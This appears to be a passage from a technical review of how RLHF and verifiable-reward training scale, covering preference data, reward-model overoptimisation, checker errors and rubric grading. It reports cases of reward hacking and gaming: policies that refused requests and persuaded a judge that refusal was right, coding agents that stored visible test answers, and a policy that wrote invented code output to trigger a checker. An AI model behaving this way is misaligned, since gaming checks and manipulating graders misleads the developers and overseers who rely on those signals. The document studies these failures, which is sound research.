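The amount of preference data at which the same 72-billion-parameter model stopped improving depended heavily on the test. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the model chose the best of 256 answers from another model, and an AI judge graded the chosen answers. Results peaked at 0.6 million comparisons on AlpacaEval, whose judge tended to favor long answers, but improved until 10 million on Arena-Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers. Direct tests of subjective preference levelled off at around 3 million. A study using only AlpacaEval could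 therefore have reported a threshold less than a tenth of that found with Arena-Hard.

Forum votes can also replace some of the comparisons a developer would otherwise have to buy. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on more conventional preference data. With about 7,000 comparisons, starting from the forum-trained model raised agreement with chat users from 64.8% to 66.7%. With about 800,000, the gain was smaller, from 68.1% to 68.9%.

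### Forty million pairs, checked and unchecked

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after a two-stage check. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, using search engines and running code when needed. Language models then labeled similar pairs, using the verified ones as examples. Over eight rounds, the researchers focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong, and built up about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the rest without further human help.

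Researchers used an early version of the data, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model. When they checked the pairs first, scores rose at every stage, with the largest gains when they added the most data.

Training on just 1.8% of that early set, about 290,000 checked pairs, was enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

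It also predicted chat users' preferences correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the earlier model. The subjective results in *WorldPM*, by contrast, were flat. One plausible reason for the difference is that much of the Skywork data compares chatbot answers, which are closer to the test than forum posts are. It is unclear how much of the gain came from having more data, because the checking and the mix of sources also differed.

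The researchers also compared ways of checking labels, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What the human annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new data | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol | 74.2 |

The annotators in each condition worked on a different sample of pairs, and the choice of sample alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 points from unaided judgement could be noise. The gain of 3.2 points from the full protocol is much less likely to be noise. At OpenAI's old rate, a gain that large would have taken almost three doublings of the data.

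### Labels from models

AI-generated labels are a cheap way to get more comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the score rose by only 0.1 points when language models filtered the data without human guidance. It rose by a further 0.9 points when the models were shown similar pairs that people had already labeled. Human labels were still useful, and each one could guide the labeling of many other pairs.

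When a model supplies the labels, accuracy also measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories labelled by Reddit votes, and it matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs as training data for smaller judges. These judges were generative reward models, which write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it, instead of producing a score. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the large model from 60.0% to 83.2%.

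The small judge matches the large model's labels 83.2% of the time. This is higher than the large model's 79% agreement with the votes, but the two figures measure agreement with different targets. If the two models' errors were independent, the small judge would match the votes only about 69% of the time (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21). A single model's labels are more consistent than a crowd's, so they are easier to predict, whether or not they are right.

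Some developers avoid the problem by building pairs whose better answer they already know. The training data for *RightDiff* (2026), another generative reward model, includes working programs paired with versions that contain deliberate bugs. Its developers started with about 109,000 pairs and used 50,000 for SFT. For reinforcement learning, they chose 5,000 that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts, for the same reason that developers discard unanimous groups in GRPO.

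### Slow growth without a plateau

A reward model is only useful if it leads to better answers, so its accuracy is an indirect measure of how much the data help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the improvement in answers more directly. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and used its labels to train much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average score that the selected answers received from the large model.

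Their theory treats the task as choosing the best item from a random sample. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the comparisons reveal nothing about any others. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of n answers grows roughly with the square root of log n. The possible gain is then at most

σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread in answer quality and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt.

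The measured gains followed this shape closely for the smallest reward model, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but a straight line had an R² of only 0.571. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the same shape still fitted, slightly less well. On the fitted curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but would need 500 times as many new comparisons. A model produced these labels and one fixed policy produced all the answers, so the experiment leaves out human disagreement and stale data.

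Accuracy on comparisons like those in the training set keeps rising slowly into the millions, at least until disagreement among labelers stops it. Large reward models also keep getting better at recognizing errors. Performance on unrelated tasks flattens early when the data come from one narrow source, as does agreement with general taste when the data are forum votes. Unchecked pairs from mixed sources may add nothing. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general threshold at 10,000 or 65,000 comparisons. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons would probably gain more from new prompts, answers from the current policy and better-equipped labelers than from another 100,000 of the same kind.

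## Training against a learned reward: why gains stop

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves at first. If training continues, the reward keeps rising, but the answers stop getting better and may get worse. This is called overoptimisation, and it is the main reason to doubt that RLHF keeps improving models as developers spend more compute on it.

1. A reward model is only a proxy for quality, so it overrates some bad answers.
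2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or merely overrated.
3. As the policy moves away from the answers in the reward model's training data, overrated answers supply more and more of its reward.
4. True quality therefore peaks and then falls, and extra compute only carries the policy further past the peak.

Nobody disputes that reward models make mistakes. The rest of the argument is about what happens during training, which researchers can measure.

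### A model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which they called the "gold" model, as true quality, because having people judge answers throughout training was too expensive. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these smaller models, using PPO without a KL penalty, and also scored its answers with the gold model.

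The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where R is the gain over the starting model and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant a reflects how quickly the policy improves, and b how strongly overoptimisation counteracts the improvement. Gao and colleagues found this formula by trial and error, and they warn that it probably fails very close to the starting model.

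The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or 4.5, where the gain is 1.8. This is a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The gain falls to zero at d = e^2.5, or 12.2, which is about 148 nats, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

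In runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the formula, the gain always disappears at 2.7 times the value of d at which it peaks. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without any training of the policy. The gold score then followed R(d) = d(a − b d), which also rises and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

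### Why random errors are not enough

Mistakes in a reward model don't by themselves make quality fall. Suppose that the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a bell curve. When training raises the score, Gao and colleagues show, true quality is expected to rise by a fixed fraction of that amount:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

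If the variances are equal, half of any rise in reward is real improvement. Noise makes training less efficient, but answers still improve as the reward rises.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because reward models fail on answers unlike those they learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. This explanation supports the third step of the argument, but if unfamiliar answers are the problem, developers can address it by labeling those answers and retraining the reward model.

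### Moving the peak

A larger reward model gives a higher and later peak. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while b fell steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The table uses illustrative values to show how much the peak depends on b when a is 1.

| b | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is gone |
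|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 nats | 1.4 | 55 nats |
| 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.8 | 148 nats |
| 0.3 | 106 nats | 3.1 | 786 nats |

Reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak by more than 70% and lets the policy move much further before it starts to get worse. Investing in the reward model can therefore make more policy training worthwhile. Raychev and colleagues found that this benefit continues even when the reward model is larger than the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as reward models. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the largest produced the best policy.

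More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' runs, though they found no clean formula for the effect. Their minimum of about 2,000 comparisons may not apply elsewhere. Larger reward models needed just as many comparisons before they began to learn. This contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, and the researchers suspected a quirk of their setup. Aouad and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, which would be surprising if reward models learned almost nothing from the first 2,000.

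Aouad and colleagues' theory also connects the amount of data to how far a policy should move. Besides the limit set by the number of comparisons M, they derived a limit set by the KL divergence K, so the possible gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ and p are the spread in quality and the chance of relevance, as before. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. That figure doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because the researchers tested their law by choosing among or reweighting existing answers, not by training a policy. But it does suggest that a developer would need enormous amounts of data to keep extending a run.

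### The same pattern without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and no reward model ever scores unfamiliar answers. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point, and they used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

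With loose constraints, the models performed best after about a quarter of the data and began to get worse before they had seen any comparison twice. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in performance matters more than the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues blame DPO's loss, which doesn't constrain the policy enough. It widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but many policies produce the same gap, including some that make poor answers outside the dataset more likely. The models did exploit length, but penalising it didn't solve the problem.

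The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls overoptimisation remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It does occur across both, but its severity varies. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A developer who tested only small models could easily conclude that preference training peaks earlier than it does in larger ones.

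### Gains that level off

Most of these experiments define true quality as another model's score. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, measured it with ordinary benchmarks instead. They trained more than 20 models with policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from human preferences and from mathematics and programming answers marked right or wrong.

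First they varied the number of answers that a 9-billion-parameter policy wrote for each prompt in training, from one to 16. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number from one to four. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, performance dropped significantly at 16 answers. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

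| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With the larger reward model, generating four times as many answers per prompt added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Replacing the 9-billion-parameter reward model with the 32-billion-parameter one added 1.2 points to the PPO score at four answers per prompt and 0.6 at 16. But the larger reward model made the policy worse on AlignBench, possibly because it overfitted noise in the preference data. The choice between PPO and GRPO made little difference.

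More prompts didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts, and the reward rose steadily as the policy trained on them. Scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gains also shrank as policies grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so a weak reward model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The larger policies may have had less left to learn. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the larger of two policies started out better and gained less, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

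Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't scale as well as pretraining, but they couldn't tell whether inaccurate rewards or weak optimisation was to blame. One result points towards weak optimisation. Using the reward model just to pick the best of several answers from the untrained policy improved scores much more than training with the same number of answers per prompt. The reward model could evidently identify better answers than the policy learned to produce.

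The reward model may still be at fault, though. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the reward model was scoring familiar kinds of answers. It may have been much less accurate on the answers the policy wrote later in training. Gao and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence that reward errors can make training harmful, while Hou and colleagues' is better evidence that gains on real tasks can run out early. Neither shows how often reward errors cause gains to run out early.

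### Fresh comparisons each round

The most direct remedy is to retrain the reward model each round on comparisons of the current policy's answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same, the gain increases by

b d log k.

In the example where one long run ended with no gain at d = 12.2, splitting the run into two rounds would give a gain of 3.4, three rounds 5.4 and four rounds 6.8. Each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula must stop holding once rounds become short enough, since otherwise a developer could increase the gain without limit by shortening them.

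Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though a little overoptimisation remained. For most methods, the gains were small after the third round.

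Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, and only part of the benefit came from having more data. Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, so comparisons of the policy's recent answers help even when the total amount of data stays the same.

Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round. When they continued from the previous policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Restarting discards the earlier policies, so the compute used to train them contributes only to better reward models. The models were very small, and it is unknown whether large ones also level off after three rounds.

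### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that a bad answer won't fool all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this as an alternative to larger reward models, which aren't always available. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest, can reduce overoptimisation substantially, especially when labels are noisy.

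The benefit of averaging models depends on how similar their errors are. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by 80%. If each pair of models' errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 40%, and it can't exceed 50% however many models are added.

Reward models often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they came from finetuning the same model several times. Even with separate pretraining, the policies exploited errors that every model in the ensemble made. Pretraining several models just to combine their scores is also expensive. Wolf and colleagues tried a cheaper option, averaging the reward models left over from earlier rounds, but it did no better than using the latest one alone, at least with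 their smaller reward models.

### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before giving a score might catch errors that a quick judgement would miss. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. As usual, policies trained with non-reasoning judges kept gaining reward while the gold judge's scores began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold judge too. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did better than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion.

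When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had earned high scores by refusing requests and persuading the judge that refusing was right. This strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, one 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

Every experiment that uses a gold model, including Gao and colleagues', defines the gold score as true quality. But the gold model also makes errors, and with enough training a policy can exploit those too. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once policies could manipulate the reward.

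Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight comparisons the judges that didn't reason trained better policies. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gain by the end of training, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for policies trained with the other judges. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

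A difference in the judges' training may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues first taught their judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and found that step essential. Raychev and colleagues' gold model produced no reasoning to copy, so their judges learned only from whether their verdicts were right.

But I wouldn't put much weight on Raychev and colleagues' ranking. When they had another model compare the best stories from two of the eight settings, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of the two settings, 94% of those stories began with the same line. Reasoning may well improve judges, but neither study shows that it lets a developer train for longer and get answers people prefer.

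Reasoning judges are expensive, too. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

### Stopping early

A developer can accept that quality will peak and stop training at that point. The KL penalty has much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence, although they thought other settings might change this result.

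The peak is hard to find because the reward keeps rising beyond it. A tight constraint can stop training much too soon. When Raychev and colleagues reduced DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002, which lets the policy move further, its best rating rose from 357 to 1,122. But Rafailov and colleagues' loosely constrained models passed their peak within the first quarter of the data. No fixed setting will be right for every run, so developers need a separate check on quality, preferably by people. Stopping at the peak keeps the gain already made but doesn't make further compute useful.

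### Preference rewards at Microsoft in 2026

Developers still use learned rewards, but they combine them with other checks. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report from Microsoft AI, describes a model made by training three specialists separately and merging them. One specialised in science, mathematics and competitive programming, another in coding and tool use, and the third in helpfulness and safety. Human preferences mattered mainly for the third.

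Microsoft AI trained its reward model only on human ratings. The model rates several answers together, each from 1 to 5, which makes the scores easier to compare, but the ratings of later answers are noisier. Microsoft AI so runs the model once for each answer, with a different answer first each time, and keeps only the first answer's rating. The reward is the probability that the model gives that answer a 5. Annotators also check the reward model by rating answers from the training run itself, where Gao and colleagues' results suggest it is most likely to fail.

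Two other kinds of reward supplement the learned reward. AI judges score answers against written criteria, which developers can change without collecting new comparisons. Simple programs check requirements such as a word limit. Microsoft AI found the programs harder to exploit than the other rewards and uses them to correct for known biases. AI judges tend to favor long answers, for example, so a program penalizes answers outside the normal length range for the prompt.

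Adding all these scores together would let a high score on one hide a failure on another. In an audit, the reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. An unsafe answer therefore gets the lowest possible reward, however well written it is.

For some other prompts, a less important reward counts only when every answer in the group ties on the more important one. The reward model's scores decide which answers training reinforces only if all of them follow the prompt's instructions. Otherwise only the instruction-following scores count, so the policy can't make up for ignoring an instruction by writing in a style the reward model scores highly.

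After merging the specialists, Microsoft AI ran a short final stage of reinforcement learning with much the same rewards, to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. It had to include some science and coding problems because the model's reasoning slowly got worse without them. The report's main plots of steady improvement over long runs come from the science and coding specialists. The report presents no similar evidence for training on preferences, where it focuses on balancing the rewards and preventing the policy from exploiting them.

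## Verifiable rewards: what can be checked and how checkers fail

A verifiable reward comes from checking the outcome of an attempt, while a learned reward comes from a model of people's judgements. Either can be wrong, but a developer can check a verifiable reward by working the problem again or running the program on more inputs, whereas the only way to check a reward model's score is to collect more opinions.

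### What a check establishes

Most tasks are checkable only in part. The table starts with the easiest to check.

| Task | What a check can establish | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical answer | The final number matches the key | The key is right and the reasoning was sound |
| A program with unit tests | It gives the expected results on the tested inputs | It works on all other inputs |
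| A proof in Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement means the same as the original problem |
| A working website | Pages load, and scripted clicks give the expected results | The features work together, and people find the site usable |
| A research report | Certain facts and citations are present | Those were the right facts to ask for, and the rest is accurate |
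| A kind reply | Little beyond its length or the absence of certain words | A person would find it kind |

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers the most certain check, because a small core program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. But someone has to translate the problem into Lean first, and the translation can be wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a computer confirmed that the statement was unprovable, trivially true or otherwise unsound. Some errors are easy to miss. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning.

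A proof can also rest on a false statement that was translated faithfully. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports that an AI agent searching its Lean code for contradictions exposed a mistranslation and a faithfully translated error from the published literature.

### Cheap to run, expensive to write

The argument that verifiable rewards allow scaling has three premises. First, checks cost little to run, so a developer can run millions of them. Second, a fixed rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, as a learned model of human preferences can. Third, a check doesn't need a worked solution, so a model can learn from solutions that nobody has written down.

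The first premise is true of running a check, since comparing two numbers takes almost no computation and nobody has to read the answer. Writing a reliable check is harder. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 examples from BIRD, a popular dataset in which a model turns questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. One researcher corrected each example and a second verified the correction.

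Better checks can also be slower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a mathematics checker that applies rules first and then uses a language model. This checker improved the trained policy's score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

### Correct answers that fail

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run is good evidence that a policy can learn without worked solutions, but the policy must occasionally produce a correct answer. In the mathematical model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a solution that starts with zero probability stays there.

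The checker also has to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 answers that a widely used mathematics checker had marked wrong. Two language models both classed 38.5% of them as correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one that the models had misclassified. The checker's errors were most often caused by ordinary words in the answer, formatting and notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also lists differences in units as a cause.

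That 38.5% is a share of the answers the checker rejected, not of all correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

False rejections waste training compute. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the checker rejected every answer in the group for half of the prompts, while the language models rejected every answer for only 35%. The policy could have learned from the other 15% of prompts, but the checker's false rejections prevented it.

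Software tests have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model's patch has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required one specific implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail.

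Training on such a test rewards a policy for guessing or remembering what the original programmer did. This weakens the third premise most in software, where there are many ways to write a correct program.

### Wrong answers that pass

The second premise, that a fixed rule doesn't degrade during training, is only partly true. The rule gives the same verdict on the same answer however long training lasts, but its error rate also depends on which answers the policy gives, and those change. The premise is the usual reason for dropping the KL penalty when a checker supplies the reward, and Lambert broadly agrees with it in *Q&A 3*.

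Several groups have looked for wrong patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that had too few tests, and found that 15.7% of the patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) rejected 26.8% of accepted patches after an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for each one. The auditor applied a strict standard, counting any difference in behaviour from the reference patch as an error.

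Tougher tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project whose developers had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were tied to the reference patch's particular behaviour. After those changes, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

The gap between passing the tests and doing the task can be much larger for big programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features as they worked, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. In some programs, features that worked alone failed when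 combined, and a few programs stored the answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. I would treat that as a rough guide, because their fit for the most severe cases, about 27 points, explains only a fifth of the variation between runs. They also call the whole gap reward hacking, although some of it must come from models failing at a hard task without cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with lack of skill being part of the cause.

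### What checker errors do to training

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) identifies two rival accounts of training a policy on a faulty checker, one in which training tolerates the checker's errors and one in which it amplifies them.

The case for tolerance starts with a simple calculation. Suppose a checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the policy learns from the difference,

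J = t − f.

Gupta and Joshi report that on one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50.

Rad and colleagues predict that a policy improves whenever J is above zero and gets worse whenever J is below zero. As long as J is above zero, checker errors should change how fast the policy learns but not the level it eventually reaches. Their experiments on Python problems confirmed the reversal at zero. With a limited training budget, however, slower learning means a lower score. At a J of 0.3, the policy reached about 15% or 16%, compared with 20.8% for a clean checker.

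The calculation assumes that errors are random. Other researchers have tested several kinds of error:

- Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and reversed test results at random.
- Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model on wrong answer keys, taken from a model's own mistakes, and trained other models on BIRD before and after correcting it.
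- Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with either the three or so tests that normally come with each problem or a separate set of about 105.
- Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used decimal arithmetic and a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

The table compares each result with training on a clean checker. The tests differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

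| Error | Task | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Results reversed for a whole group of answers, 20% of the time | Python | under 1 |
| The same, 30% of the time | Python | 2.0 |
| Results reversed for single answers, 10% of the time | Python | 3.6 |
| 10% of answer keys wrong | Mathematics | 1.5 |
| All answer keys wrong | Mathematics | 9.8 |
| 62% of examples faulty | Database queries | 5 to 12 |
| About 3 tests per problem, not 105 | Python | 0.2 |
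| Any answer containing "Certainly" accepted | Arithmetic | 21.3 |
| Any answer containing "python" accepted | Arithmetic | 85.0 |

Reversing a whole group does little harm because it flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size, which is 60% at p = 20%, 20% at 40% and zero at 50%. Consistent with this, Plesner and colleagues saw large losses at 40% and above. They measured these scores on only 90 problems, so the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

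Wrong answer keys do more lasting damage because each question keeps the same wrong key, so the errors never average out. Zhu and Kang also explain why some earlier studies found wrong keys nearly harmless. About 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in a dataset from that earlier work were correct.

Zhang's result is the most reassuring, because the errors came from tests that developers use. The thin tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes were for programs with real bugs, yet performance on new problems was barely worse. The false passes were there from the first steps and didn't become more common, so the policy was not learning to exploit gaps in the tests. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and a stronger policy trained for longer might learn to do so.

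In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy could trigger the checker's error at any time. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy added a polite opening and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it had little incentive to improve. When the trigger was "python", it began to write code with invented output and so unlearned the arithmetic. A checker's error rate at the start of training would not have shown which outcome would follow.

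Both accounts are therefore right about different errors. Training tolerates mistakes the policy can't control and amplifies some of those it can. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found errors of the second kind outside arithmetic. Models trained with RLVR gave the right label for each example without finding the general rule they were supposed to find.

Developers cannot detect this from a rising reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run can be insufficient to determine the policy's true accuracy. Developers therefore need a separate check on at least some of the answers, as they do with a reward model.

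### Rubrics and model graders

No program can compare a medical explanation with an answer key. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each of them. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

An answer that meets two criteria, weighted 1 and 0.7, but misses a third, weighted 1, scores 1.7 / 2.7, or 0.63.

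*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach at Scale AI, which sells training data. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually working from a reference answer. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up scores for individual criteria.

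In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
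| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from expert knowledge, which someone has to supply for every prompt.

In the study's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned that model's grading biases. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method beat training on the judge's scores without a rubric by 7% in relative terms, compared with as much as 31% on HealthBench.

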